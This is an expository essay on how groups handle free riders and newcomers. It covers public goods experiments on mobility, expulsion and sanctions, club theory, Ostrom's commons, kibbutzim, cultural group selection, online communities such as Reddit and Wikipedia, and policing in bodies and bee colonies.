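### Free riders follow cooperators

Ehrhart and Keser (1999), in *Mobility and Cooperation*, let players change groups, and no group could refuse anybody. They divided 90 students into ten populations of nine, each starting as three groups of three. In each of the next 29 rounds, a player could stay, move to another group or start a new group alone. Moving carried a fee of 5 points. Players could see what each group had contributed in the past.

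In larger groups, each contributed token produced more in total but less for each member. In a group of three, a token returned 0.6 points to each member, so if all three contribute their 10 tokens, each gets 18 points. If a free rider joins, the return drops to 0.55 and the three get 16.5 each. The free rider also keeps their own 10 tokens and gets 26.5, or 21.5 after paying to move, compared with 10 in a group where nobody contributes.

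The players behaved much as this example suggests. Groups with high contributions attracted new members, but contributions then tended to fall and members left. The more cooperative players left earlier and moved to smaller groups, and the less cooperative players followed them. Players started 32 new groups. In 21 of them, the founder contributed all 10 tokens while still alone, even though each token then returned only 0.7. Ehrhart and Keser interpret this as a way for founders to show others that they were willing to cooperate.

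Contributions averaged 5.17 tokens out of 10 over the 30 rounds and declined only slightly. Open entry therefore ruined one group after another without ending cooperation in the population, much as Colizzi and Hogeweg's simulated copiers survived by staying ahead of their parasites. But Ehrhart and Keser had no comparison group in which players couldn't move. *Mobile Social Dilemmas in an Experiment*, a later study of 40 groups, compared different levels of mobility. Groups went through the same cycle faster when moving was easier, but average cooperation stayed the same.

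Cooperators have reasons besides lost earnings to leave free riders. *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc, 2019), a survey of 62 papers, describes an experiment by Robbett in which some players benefited more from the shared good than others. The players who benefited most contributed more, and they moved away from the rest even when extra members didn't harm them financially. Crowding explained only about half of the movement.

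### Voting people out

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (2005), Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman let the group decide who stayed. In their experiment, 128 students played 15-round games in groups of 16. Each player got 10 experimental dollars a round, and each dollar contributed returned 20 cents to every member, or $3.20 in total.

Without expulsion, average contributions began at 67% of what players had, fell to 31% by the third round and reached 8% in the last. With expulsion, players saw what everyone had contributed and could vote to expel someone after every round except the last. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player moved permanently to a second group, where everyone got only $5 a round. Average contributions rose from 83% to about 98% by the twelfth round.

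The payoffs explain why the threat was so effective:

1. If all 16 players contribute everything, each earns $32 a round.
2. A player who keeps their $10 for one round earns $40, a gain of $8.
3. If the others then vote that player out, they earn about $5 a round in the second group, where most players soon stopped contributing. They lose about $27 for each remaining round.

In the last round there was no vote to fear, and contributions fell sharply.

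Most of the time, players didn't vote against anyone. Groups lost an average of 4.5 members if they had first played without expulsion, and 2.25 if they could expel members from the start. The players voted out were nearly always the lowest contributors. Players who received votes but weren't expelled responded by contributing more.

A boundary might raise cooperation by changing who is in the group (*screening*) or how members behave (*incentive*), and this experiment can partly separate the two. Of the 52 players who played both versions and were not expelled, 51 contributed more when the group could expel them, and the other gave everything both times. Removing free riders can't by itself explain why the same people gave more. These players always faced expulsion in their second game, so experience might have played a part, but groups that faced it in their first game began with contributions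 of 87%.

In this game, each contributed dollar paid every member 20 cents however many members there were, so free riders didn't use up any of the good and expelling them saved the others nothing. Expulsions actually reduced the remaining members' earnings. The expelled players had contributed just over $6 on average in their last round, which was worth about $1.20 a round to each remaining member, and everyone who voted for a successful expulsion paid another 25 cents. If all the players had cared only about their own earnings, and had known this about each other, nobody would have voted to expel anyone and nobody would have had reason to fear expulsion. The threat worked because enough players were willing to lose money to carry it out.

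Average earnings were higher with expulsion than without it, even counting the players the group voted out. But Cinyabuguma and colleagues also found that cooperation fell much more in the last round than it does in experiments where players talk beforehand or where high contributors play together. They suspect that the constant threat of expulsion kept players from learning to trust each other. A village that relies on expulsion may therefore have trouble whenever it can't watch its members.

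Later experiments varied the threat of expulsion. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could vote to expel others only once, after the fifth of 15 rounds. In one version they could also vote after the tenth round on whether to punish the remaining players, and contributions rose in anticipation of that vote. Guido and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Maier-Rigaud and colleagues with groups of six, in which voting was free and expelled players sat out the rest of the game. Contributions averaged about 80% to 85% of what players had. But free riders sometimes voted to expel high contributors, so controlling membership helps cooperators only if they control the vote.

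### Guarding the way in or the way out

Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2008), in *Endogenous Group Formation*, compared three rules for changing groups: players could move freely, needed the members' approval to enter, or needed their approval to leave. According to Guido and colleagues, each game had twelve players and lasted 20 rounds, and members voting on a request could see the player's last five contributions.

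Contributions were highest when groups could refuse applicants. Rejected players tended to contribute more until a group accepted them. An entry rule can therefore encourage people to contribute before they join, provided that members can see how applicants have behaved elsewhere. When groups could refuse to let members leave, contributions declined from the early rounds. High contributors couldn't get away from free riders, and members who were refused permission to leave retaliated by giving less.

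Groups that controlled entry stayed small, which was a serious disadvantage. In this game an additional member didn't reduce anyone's benefit, so the twelve players would have done best in a single group. Players contributed the most when they controlled entry, but they earned less on average than under the other two rules. Groups turned away people who might have become contributors, which is the danger suggested by Marwell and Oliver's objection to Olson.

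Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2009), in *Coming and going*, repeated the comparison with a good that became crowded as groups grew. Guido and colleagues report that this time controlling entry raised total earnings as well as contributions. The experiment's abstract reports only that it raised average earnings for some. Either way, controlling entry did more for earnings when extra members caused crowding.

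Members who can't expel a free rider may still be able to leave. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, tested this option in pairs who played only once, which ruled out effects of reputation and learning. Each player had 20 tokens. Keeping a token earned a player 3 points, while contributing it earned each player 2 points.

In one version, each player first chose whether to take part or take 61 points, slightly more than the 60 each would get if neither contributed. The game went ahead only if both agreed to play. In another version, both players contributed and saw each other's contribution, and then either could cancel the game and give both 61 points.

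Players contributed 22% of their tokens when they had no choice about taking part, 22% when they could decline to enter and 47% when they could cancel afterwards. The option to cancel gave contributors a credible threat against free riders. A player who gave 10 tokens to a free rider would get 50 points while the free rider got 80, but cancelling would give both players 61.

Letting people choose whether to enter did not screen out free riders. When the alternative to playing was worth 61 points, 86% took part. In a further version, Nosenzo and Tufano raised the alternative to 70 points, and half stayed out. Those who played still contributed about 22% on average, because cooperative people were no more likely than others to enter.

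This is some of the clearest evidence for an incentive effect, since partners couldn't select each other after seeing any behaviour. But the result probably depends heavily on group size. A free rider in a pair loses everything they hoped to gain if their partner leaves, while a free rider in a group of 16 loses only one member's contribution when someone leaves.

### Choosing to live under sanctions

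Policing may work even if anyone can enter a group. Guido and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which Özgür Gürerk and colleagues let players choose between two groups before each of 30 rounds. Only one group let its members spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

Only a third of the players began in the group with sanctions. In the first round, 5% of them were free riders, compared with 44% of the players in the other group, so the prospect of punishment kept most free riders out from the start. Free riders in the group without sanctions did well at first, which drew more players to that group. As contributions there declined, players moved to the group with sanctions, where even former free riders began contributing everything. Eventually, members needed to punish each other only occasionally.

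Neither group turned anyone away, so this result counts against the claim that a group needs a closed boundary. It is consistent with Krasnow and colleagues' simulations, in which members reformed free riders without expelling them. People also changed their behavior when they switched groups, which suggests that incentives had an effect, although by then they had watched cooperation collapse in the first group and may have learned from that too. In a follow-up, Gürerk gave players a report on how earlier players had fared. More of them chose the group with punishment from the start, and eventually all of them did.

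Sanctions depend on members knowing what others have done. Guido and colleagues report that Nicklisch and colleagues varied how accurately players saw each other's contributions. When the information was correct only half the time, most players chose a group without sanctions. Members with bad information can punish cooperators by mistake, so groups that can't observe their members well have more reason to be selective about whom they admit.

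### Requirements that put free riders off

A group can also impose a sacrifice on everyone who joins. In 1992 the economist Laurence Iannaccone used this idea to explain why some religious groups make demands that seem to produce nothing, such as rules that set members apart from their neighbours. He argued that these demands reduce free riding by discouraging people who intend to give little from joining, and by making activities outside the group less rewarding, so members put more into the group.

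Religious groups combine these effects, so the effects are hard to tell apart. Aimone, Iannaccone and other colleagues recreated the demands in a public goods game without religion. Each of four players had 10 tokens, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 to each player. Players also chose how much of the value of the tokens they kept they were willing to give up, from 5% to 45%. The experimenters grouped players who made similar choices and imposed the group's average choice on all four.

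This sacrifice falls most heavily on free riders. In the strictest possible group, a player who keeps all 10 tokens gets only 5.5 for them, while a player who contributes all 10 loses nothing. Among players who had played the standard game first, 14 of the 25 conditional cooperators chose more than the minimum sacrifice, but none of the 12 free riders did.

To separate the effect of screening from the effect of incentives, Aimone and colleagues randomly assigned another 40 players to groups. These players faced similar sacrifices but hadn't chosen them. The table shows average contributions out of 10 tokens, and a slash separates the first and second rounds of the sacrifice game.

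| Share of private value lost | Players who chose | Players assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| 35% to 45% | 7.00 / 7.25 | 4.06 / 4.38 |
| 10% to 30% | 3.59 / 2.96 | 2.67 / 4.17 |
| 5% | 1.92 / 1.40 | 4.50 / 1.83 |

Players who chose the strictest groups gave about 3 tokens more than players assigned to such groups, which is evidence of screening. The incentive effect is less consistent. In the first round, players assigned to the strictest groups gave slightly less than those assigned to the most lenient ones, so the sacrifice itself doesn't seem to have made people more generous, but in the second round they gave 2.5 tokens more. Some of these comparisons included few players (only 12 chose the strictest groups in the first round), so the effect sizes are uncertain.

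The same figures suggest that sorting concentrated cooperation in some groups without increasing it overall. Free riders whom the strict groups kept out played with each other instead. Across all groups, the players who chose their group gave an average of 3.0 tokens in the first round and 2.7 in the second. If the randomly assigned players had been spread over strict and lenient groups in the same proportions, they would have averaged 3.8 and 2.8. A strict group may therefore be highly cooperative while the wider population cooperates no more than before.

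About one in six free riders still joined the strict groups, choosing more than the minimum sacrifice in the hope of benefiting from the cooperators. For most levels of sacrifice, they gained at most about 1 point on average and came out ahead only about half the time. If strict groups had been much more profitable for free riders, more would have joined until the advantage disappeared. A requirement like this can make free riders rare, but it probably can't keep them all out.

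The sacrifice people make to join a group can benefit others. Guido and colleagues describe an experiment by Brekke and colleagues in which players chose between a group that paid each member a bonus and one that gave the same money to the Red Cross. People who had contributed more in an earlier game tended to choose the charitable group, and cooperation stayed high there while it declined in the other group. In a version where the charitable group received no extra money, few players, if any, chose it and cooperation broke down.

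Sorting players into groups can help sustain cooperation even when the players don't choose the groups themselves. In an experiment that Cinyabuguma and colleagues cite, the experimenters grouped together the people who had contributed most at first, and these groups sustained cooperation better than randomly formed ones. Guido and colleagues combined results from many experiments and found no significant difference in contributions between groups that players formed and groups that experimenters formed. Cooperators were also no more likely to end up with other cooperators when players chose their groups. Who belongs to a group therefore seems to matter more than whether its members chose each other.

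### Clubs, and goods that no one can fence

James Buchanan's theory of clubs explains how large a group should be when it can exclude people. In an invented example, a swimming pool costs $900 a year to run, and each member adds crowding that reduces everyone's enjoyment by $1. With n members, each pays $900/n in dues and loses $n in enjoyment.

With 10 members, each pays $90 in dues and loses $10 in enjoyment to crowding, for a total burden of $100. With 90 members, the total is again $100, but $10 is dues and $90 is crowding. The burden is lowest at 30 members, when each pays $30 in dues and loses $30 in enjoyment, for a total of $60. The club therefore admits a thirtieth member but turns away a thirty-first, even if that person is honest and willing to pay.

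In Buchanan's theory, a group limits its numbers because of crowding, not free riders. The pool prevents free riding by admitting only people who pay. If extra members caused no crowding, the best group would include everyone who wanted to swim. Guido and colleagues describe an experiment by Charness and Yang that fits this reasoning. Players in a population of nine could leave their groups, expel others or merge with other groups. When larger groups were always more productive, players formed a single group of nine, but when the gains stopped at four members, groups averaged about four. Expelled players could later rejoin a group.

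Buchanan's approach fails for goods such as a stable climate, because no country can exclude another from them. But a group can still reward contributors with a different benefit that it can withhold from others, as Olson's union did with insurance. The economist William Nordhaus proposed such an arrangement, a *climate club*, in 2015. Members would agree to a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a tariff on imports from countries that didn't join. Outsiders would still enjoy the cooler climate but would have worse access to members' markets.

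Suppose reducing its emissions would cost a country 10, and its own share of the climate benefit is worth 1. Without tariffs, it would lose 9 by joining the club, so it stays out. If the club's tariffs would cost it 12 as an outsider, joining leaves it 3 better off. But the club has to be large, because if its members buy only a tenth as much from the country, the tariffs cost it only about 1.2 and it still stays out. The club's first members face the same problem as the rare choosy yeast cells, because the boundary doesn't protect them until many others adopt it.

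In Nordhaus's economic model, agreements without penalties collapse until only minimal emission cuts remain, but fairly small tariffs on nonmembers can hold together a large club that makes substantial cuts. This is a prediction about how countries would respond to incentives rather than an observation of a real club. It depends on members being willing to impose the tariffs and on outsiders not starting a trade war over them.

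### Commons, communes and kibbutzim

Laboratory players stay together for an hour or two, while real communities can make and revise rules over generations. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied groups that managed shared resources such as pastures, fisheries and groundwater. Collins, in *Design principles for the efficacy of groups*, lists eight principles that she identified:

1. The group has clearly defined boundaries.
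2. Its rules fit local conditions, and what members get is in proportion to what they give.
3. People whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. Somebody monitors behaviour.
5. Penalties start small and increase.
6. Members have a way to resolve conflicts.
7. Authorities recognise the group's right to organise itself.
8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation, one inside another.

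Boundaries are the first item on Ostrom's list, which also includes policing and a say in decisions. One of her best-known cases, the Swiss village of Törbel, used several of these together. From the fifteenth century it kept its alpine pasture for villagers, and an outsider who bought land there gained no right to graze. In 1517 it also ruled that no villager could send more cows up the mountain than they could feed over the winter. This limit prevented villagers from overusing the pasture, and neighbours could easily check it by looking in the barn.

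Cases like Törbel undermine the ecologist Garrett Hardin's view that a commons can survive only if the state takes it over or the users divide it into private property. We can't tell from them how much of the success came from the boundary, because villages that restrict entry usually watch their members as well. Cooperation may also help create the boundary, since neighbours who already trust each other will find it easier to agree on one and enforce it.

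Survivorship bias is another difficulty. Villages whose pastures have lasted five centuries share many rules, but some villages with the same rules may have failed and left few records. Ostrom reduced this problem by also examining failures. Still, nobody assigned boundaries to villages at random, as Aimone and colleagues did with sacrifices.

Ostrom, David Sloan Wilson and Michael Cox later proposed that the eight principles apply to many kinds of groups, and that groups that follow them provide good conditions for selection between groups. Collins is unconvinced. He argues that if two people who trade once count as a group, then whether a group has a clear boundary depends on how the researcher describes it. His objection is a good one for loosely defined groups, but it is weaker for Törbel, where anyone could check whether the village excluded outsiders' cows.

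Iannaccone's theory of sacrifice has also led researchers to study communities that demand a lot from their members. In 2003 Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler compared nineteenth-century American communes, whose members had to give up things such as certain foods, possessions or outside contacts. Among religious communes, those with more of these requirements tended to last longer.

Screening could explain this result, because people who wanted an easy life would have gone elsewhere. Incentives could also explain it, because members with fewer outside ties had more reason to make the commune succeed. Aimone and colleagues suggest that people who join strict groups may simply like strictness or the identity that comes with it. Communes that lasted longer also had more time to add rules. Lifespans alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and comparing religious communes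 can't show whether the same demands would work without a shared faith.

Israeli kibbutzim faced a different selection problem. A traditional kibbutz shared income equally among its members, regardless of how much each produced. If one member could earn 10 outside and another could earn 4, and the kibbutz gave each of them 7, the first would gain 3 by leaving and the second would lose 3. Unless something else prevents it, the most productive members leave and less productive people apply to join.

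The economist Ran Abramitzky found that more skilled members were more likely to leave kibbutzim, and that people who moved to a kibbutz had tended to earn less than those who didn't. Kibbutzim responded by screening applicants, often with a trial period. They also owned property in common, so members who left gave up their share of it. If the first member's share were worth more to her than the extra 3 a year, she would stay.

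Abramitzky studied kibbutzim after a financial crisis in the 1980s left some much poorer than others, so that members of the poorer ones had less to lose by leaving. The richer kibbutzim were more likely to keep a high degree of equality. This is better evidence of an incentive effect than a comparison of kibbutzim that lasted with ones that didn't, because the crisis changed the value of staying for existing members. But the richer kibbutzim may also have differed in other ways, such as having better managers.

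In Ahn and colleagues' experiment, restrictions on leaving reduced cooperation, whereas on the kibbutz they helped equal sharing survive. The players trapped in the experiment were mostly contributors who wanted to escape free riders. A kibbutz member who works hard but produces little isn't a free rider, and a member who could earn much more elsewhere may object only to the sharing itself. A kibbutz that screened applicants for earning power protected its ability to share equally, but it might have turned away people who would have done every job it asked of them.

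## Can a culture keep its norms while newcomers arrive?

A trial period on a kibbutz gives the members time to judge an applicant and gives the applicant time to learn how the kibbutz works. Genetic models of migration leave out this learning. In Wright's or Taylor's model, a free rider who enters a group of cooperators remains a free rider and has free-riding offspring. But people often change their habits when they move, so two societies can exchange many members and still have different norms.

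Khan, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, points out that when women marry into a dominant culture, their children often grow up with only their fathers' language and values. The children still get half their genes from their mothers, so these marriages make the two peoples genetically more alike but leave the difference in language intact.

The theory of *cultural group selection* builds on this contrast. According to the theory, norms spread when they help a group grow, win conflicts, attract migrants or find imitators. As with genes, this works only if groups stay different for long enough.

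### How a norm survives new arrivals

*Conformist learning*, a tendency to copy whatever most people do, helps keep groups different. Suppose everyone in a large village clears the ditches. In each round, newcomers who have never cleared a ditch replace some of the residents. Then everybody, old and new, decides what to do by watching others. They might each copy one person chosen at random, or look at three people and do what most of them do. The table shows how many villagers still clear ditches after ten rounds.

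| Share of village replaced each round | Everyone copies one person | Everyone follows the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 99% |
| 10% | 35% | 93% |
| 20% | 11% | Almost nobody |

Copying one person at random passes on the village's current mix, so every round of arrivals dilutes the norm further. Following a majority reverses most of the dilution, because a newcomer who looks at three villagers will usually see at least two of them clearing ditches. In this example the norm can last indefinitely if newcomers make up less than a ninth of the village in each round, and above that it eventually disappears. The figure of a ninth comes from the invented rule about three people, but any culture that relies on conformity probably has some limit. The limit is on arrivals per round of learning, so a village that teaches newcomers quickly can admit more of them each year.

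Conformity protects whatever is already common. A diligent newcomer to a village where nobody clears the ditches will probably stop clearing them too.

Sanctions can change what newcomers do even if they don't adopt the local beliefs. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel studied United Nations diplomats in New York, whose immunity meant they didn't have to pay parking fines. Diplomats from countries with more corruption left more fines unpaid, so they seem to have brought their norms with them. In 2002 the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98%.

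*Ethnic markers*, such as an accent or a style of dress, help people decide whom to copy and whom to deal with. A newcomer can tell who speaks like a local more easily than who keeps promises or shares water in a drought. If people with the local accent also tend to follow the local norms, copying them is a good way to learn those norms. Markers can also slow assimilation, since residents may refuse to deal with a newcomer who has learned the norms but still sounds foreign.

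### How different are neighbouring societies?

Researchers can calculate F_ST for norms much as they do for genes, by measuring how much of the variation in survey answers lies between groups. In *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) did this for neighbouring countries using the World Values Survey and found an average cultural F_ST of about 0.08.

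Khan applies the F_ST condition to the median values in that comparison, which are about 0.066 for cultural traits and 0.003 for genetic ones. For a sacrifice to spread, the group's net gain from it must be more than 14.15 times the individual's loss if the trait is cultural, and more than 311.5 times if it is genetic. If half the people across two equal-sized countries have a yes-or-no trait, an F_ST of 0.066 means that about 63% have it in one country and 37% in the other. An F_ST of 0.003 means about 53% and 47%.

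Neither value is close to the F_ST of one third that ditch-clearing in our pasture requires. But suppose the village fines idle households and returns the money to everyone equally, so that a household that works ends up only 0.2 worse off than one that stays home. The group's net gain of 2 from each working household is now ten times the individual's loss, and F_ST needs to be only about 0.09. Sanctions therefore help cultural group selection both by keeping groups different and by reducing the individual's loss.

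These comparisons come from modern nations, which may be a poor guide to the past. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that small Ice Age populations could have differed more genetically. The economist Samuel Bowles made a rival estimate of 0.076 for genetic F_ST, which would give genes about as much scope for group selection as culture has today. Bell and colleagues doubt that neighbouring peoples ever differed that much.

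Cultural differences can also be small. In survey data, only about 1% to 2% of the variation in norms lies between ethnic groups in the same country, perhaps because they share schools, laws and employers. With so little variation between groups, selection among them could favor a sacrifice only if the group's gain were at least 49 times the individual's loss, and few real sacrifices meet that condition.

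### Four herding peoples in Kenya

*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) tested the theory in societies more like those of the distant past. The Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana of northern Kenya herd cattle, camels, sheep and goats. They compete for water and grazing, and sometimes raid each other for livestock. Turkana men beat and fine members of their own age group who show cowardice on a raid.

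Handley and Mathew asked 759 people about 49 norms of herding life. They also presented 16 short scenarios in which a character could help or harm a stranger, and asked what the character should do. If selection between groups has shaped norms of cooperation, people should cooperate most readily within the groups that differ most from their neighbours.

Cultural F_ST between the four peoples ranged from 0.087 to 0.215. Between clans of the same people, or between Turkana territories, it was only 0.002 to 0.058. A norm of sacrifice for one's whole people could therefore spread if the group gained about 4 to 10 times what the individual lost. A norm of sacrifice for one's clan would need a gain of at least 16 times the loss, and about 500 times for the most similar clans.

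People's answers fitted this pattern. They were more willing to cooperate with a stranger from a culturally similar group, and an increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that they would endorse cooperating. They were most willing to help a stranger in desperate need, such as an injured man on his way to hospital, and least willing to trust a stranger to sell their cow in town and bring back the money.

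But groups that live near each other also tend to have similar norms. The correlation between distance and F_ST was 0.93, which makes it hard to tell whether people favour those who share their norms or those they are likely to meet. Handley and Mathew answer that norms about raiding were the best predictor of cooperation and were less correlated with distance (0.63). This helps their case, but four peoples make only six pairs, so the evidence is weaker than one might expect from a sample of 759. Peoples who already cooperate may also visit and copy each other more, in which case cooperation would produce the similarity.

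The Rendille were an exception. They were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, which was culturally closer to them. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on staying friendly with the Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have deliberately shaped the norm, and Pinker would explain it the same way.

The F_ST condition applies only if each cooperator adds the same benefit whatever the others do. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, show that when the benefit depends on what others do, cultural differences can slow the spread of something useful. They mention the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need a harpooner and a helmsman, as well as a carpenter and a blacksmith to maintain the boat. If one village had only carpenters and another had only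 blacksmiths, F_ST for occupation would be 1 and neither village could hunt whales. A newcomer who does things differently can bring a skill that such a village lacks.

Separation also slows agreement on conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. In Beheim and Bell's model, isolated groups can keep following a minority convention long after most of the population has settled on the other.

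### When people move to the better-off group

Migration can even help good norms spread. In *Voting with your feet* (2009), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled people who tend to move from poorer, more violent societies to richer, safer ones. If the migrants adopt local norms, the norms that made the society attractive gain followers.

Suppose two villages have 100 people each. Everyone in the first clears ditches and nobody in the second does. Ten people leave the second village for the first, where the grazing is better, and two go the other way. If everyone adopts the norm of the village they move to, 108 of the 200 people now clear ditches. If they all keep their old habits, the total stays at 100, and the first village is worse off because ten of its 108 people are now free riders.

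In experiments, some groups have kept their norms as newcomers arrived and others have not. Free riders kept free riding when they moved between Ehrhart and Keser's groups, but stopped when they joined Gürerk and colleagues' group with sanctions. Entry was open in both cases, so the main difference was whether members could make free riding unprofitable.

The rate of arrival still matters. Ten newcomers in a village of 108 is about 9%, just below the limit of a ninth in the conformity example. Twenty would have made up 17% of the village, and a few more years like that would have destroyed the norm that attracted them. A village much better than its neighbours is more likely to face this problem because more people want to move there.

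Boyd and Richerson found that the outcome depends on whether local learning or migration is stronger. If learning is strong enough to keep societies different, the more attractive norm always becomes more common, though it never completely replaces the other. If migration is stronger, the less attractive norm can win when the societies that follow it start out much larger.

AIP, a publisher of physics journals, describes a model by Lee and colleagues in which individuals must give something up to move and even to keep looking for a better place, yet migration still often benefits both the migrants and society as a whole. This is another reason to doubt that a group should treat every newcomer as a threat, although we can't infer from a model of abstract cooperators and free riders how quickly real migrants adopt local norms.

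### Objections to cultural group selection

Some critics argue that the theory presupposes the cooperation it is supposed to explain. It relies on sanctions, which each villager would rather let others impose. Handley and Mathew acknowledge that they take the enforcement of norms as given and ask only what the norms require.

Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd offered a partial answer in 2001. When nearly everyone obeys a norm, people rarely have to punish anybody, so those who are willing to punish lose very little. Even a slight tendency to conform can then keep them willing. This explains how enforcement lasts once it is common, but not how it began. It may have begun because it benefited the punishers themselves. In simulations by Krasnow and colleagues, punishers gained individually by reforming people they would meet again. On this view, individual selection explains why people enforce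 norms at all, and competition between groups affects which norms they enforce. This theory is narrower than Darwin's, but it avoids the circularity.

Tooby and Cosmides (2016) object that large societies are recent, so the psychology that lets people cooperate in them must have evolved mostly in small ones. They accept that cultural group selection may have influenced cooperation, "however minutely". Their argument is about evolved abilities, and it leaves open whether competition between groups has shaped the laws and customs of the last few thousand years. Mace and Silva call the theory elegant but question the evidence about how much groups vary and what competition between them does. The evidence from the six pairs of Kenyan peoples and the national surveys is far from settling those questions.

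In *The cultural evolution of emergent group-level traits*, Smaldino (2014) argues that the theory has concentrated too much on traits that individuals share. Many of a group's most important features depend on how people in different roles work together. We can't judge whether a whaling crew can catch a whale from the share of its members who can throw a harpoon, because the crew needs one good harpooner and several people who do other jobs. F_ST, which compares how common a trait is in different groups, doesn't measure this kind of organisation.

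How a group is organised affects how much harm newcomers do. An orchestra can replace every player over thirty years and sound much the same, because each new player fills a defined part and learns from the players beside them. But one bad new conductor can do more damage than ten lazy violinists, so an organised group should worry most about whom it puts in its few critical roles.

### Online communities after a rush of newcomers

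Online communities leave records of what members wrote before and after newcomers arrived, which makes them useful for testing these ideas. A famous story of decline comes from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Every September it used to get a wave of new university students, who took a few weeks to learn its manners. In 1993 and 1994, commercial services such as AOL began giving their customers access. New people then arrived all year round, and longtime users complained of an "Eternal September". In terms of the conformity example, newcomers had begun to arrive faster than they could learn the norms.

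Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, generalised from such cases in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009). He argued that a few foolish or abusive people join a good discussion and make it less pleasant, the best contributors leave, and the lower standard attracts more foolish or abusive people. He blamed members' reluctance to exclude anyone, which they mistake for a commitment to free speech, and urged LessWrong's readers to downvote bad comments. His argument is close to the membrane claim, although downvoting polices behaviour and doesn't stop anyone from joining.

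David Chapman described a similar decline in music scenes and other subcultures in *Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths* (2015). A few creators and devoted fans (the geeks) build something new, and then casual fans (MOPs, for "members of the public") come to enjoy it. The casual fans bring money and attention but do little of the work. Eventually people Chapman calls sociopaths take over to profit from the crowd. He guesses that about six casual fans per geek is ideal and that more than ten is unworkable.

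Both essays describe something that many people recognise, but neither author counted the communities that grew without trouble. People have more reason to write about a forum that went bad than about one that absorbed its newcomers.

*Better When It Was Smaller?* (2017), by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues, looked for the predicted decline in ten of the thousands of separate discussion communities that make up Reddit. The site used to subscribe new users automatically to a default set of communities, so a community added to that set received large numbers of people who hadn't gone looking for it. The study analysed more than 45 million comments from the ten communities before and after they were added.

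Comments' average votes fell at first but soon returned to their earlier level or rose above it. Complaints about low quality didn't become more frequent, and the communities' language didn't become more like the rest of Reddit's. Members did concentrate their attention on a smaller share of posts. Communities with strong moderation kept their votes higher and had fewer complaints.

The votes are weak evidence that standards survived, because many voters were newcomers who may have liked different things. The finding about language is more convincing, since a community that newcomers had taken over would probably have started to sound like the places they came from. However, Reddit chose which communities to promote, and it probably didn't choose badly run ones. The results show that a community can survive a rush of newcomers, but not how often an ordinary one would.

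Charles Kiene and colleagues (2016) interviewed members of NoSleep, a horror-story forum that Reddit promoted. Readers must treat every story as true, an odd rule that newcomers are bound to break. NoSleep grew to millions of subscribers and, according to the people interviewed, survived without serious trouble. Kiene and colleagues credit an active and well-coordinated team of moderators, ordinary members who corrected rule-breakers, and software that caught many violations automatically. Anyone could still join, and NoSleep kept its norm by policing what people did after they arrived.

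Wikipedia shows what can happen when that policing is too harsh. The number of active editors grew rapidly until 2007, then declined for years. To find out why, Aaron Halfaker and colleagues had people rate the first edits of a sample of newcomers for *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013). The share of newcomers who were trying to help had not fallen much, but experienced editors, using software built to catch vandals, had become more likely to undo helpful newcomers' work. Newcomers whose first edits were undone were less likely to stay.

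A filter that stops most vandals can still drive away more well-meaning newcomers than vandals. Suppose, in a hypothetical group of 100 newcomers, 80 mean well and 20 are vandals. A filter that drives away 90% of the vandals and 25% of the well-meaning newcomers turns away 18 vandals and 20 potential contributors. The filter looks accurate to the editors who run it because they see the vandalism it stops but not what those 20 contributors would have written.

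Some of Wikipedia's decline may have had other causes, such as having fewer easy articles left to write. But Halfaker and colleagues also found that its written rules had become harder to change, especially for newer editors. This protected Wikipedia's norms, but it also left the people most affected by a bad norm with little power to change it.

Wikipedia's volunteers later tried teaching newcomers as well as filtering them. They set up a friendly help forum called the Teahouse and invited promising new editors to it. In a controlled trial that Jonathan Morgan and Halfaker reported in 2018, invited newcomers were somewhat more likely to still be editing months later than similar newcomers who weren't invited.

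## Is keeping free riders out enough to give a group goals of its own?

Filtering and teaching deal with newcomers, but free riders also appear among members who have always been inside. Nearly every cell in a human body descends from one fertilised egg, so the body starts without free riders. As cells divide, though, some acquire mutations that make them multiply when they should stop. These cells use up oxygen and nutrients without doing useful work, and can grow into a cancer. A boundary like the skin can't keep them out, because they arise inside it.

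Bodies have to deal with such cells from within. A cell with badly damaged DNA can destroy itself, and the immune system kills some of the mutants that don't. Lisa Abegglen and colleagues estimated in 2015 that cancer kills about 5% of elephants, compared with 11% to 25% of people, even though elephants have about a hundred times as many cells that could become cancerous. People have one copy of TP53, a gene that can make damaged cells destroy themselves, while elephants have at least 20. The two species differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that even a very large group of cells can keep free riding rare if its policing is good enough.

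Honeybee colonies have a similar problem. Guards at the entrance turn away many bees from other colonies, but workers raised inside can also take advantage of the colony. A worker can't mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and leave other workers to raise them. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that workers remove eggs laid by other workers much more readily than eggs laid by the queen.

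Relatedness helps explain why. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons, who are her brothers, is 0.25. Her relatedness to a sister's son is 0.375 if the sisters have the same father and 0.125 if they don't. If the queen has mated with k males who each father an equal share of the workers, the average for all sisters' sons is 0.125 + 0.25/k. With one mate, that is 0.375, so a worker passes on more of her genes if her sisters, rather than the queen, produce the males. With two mates, it makes no difference. With ten, a realistic number for a honeybee queen, the average is 0.15, and a worker passes on more of her genes by removing her sisters' eggs in favour of the queen's. She would pass on even more through sons of her own (0.5), which is why workers lay eggs for others to remove.

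### Marking a group off and policing it

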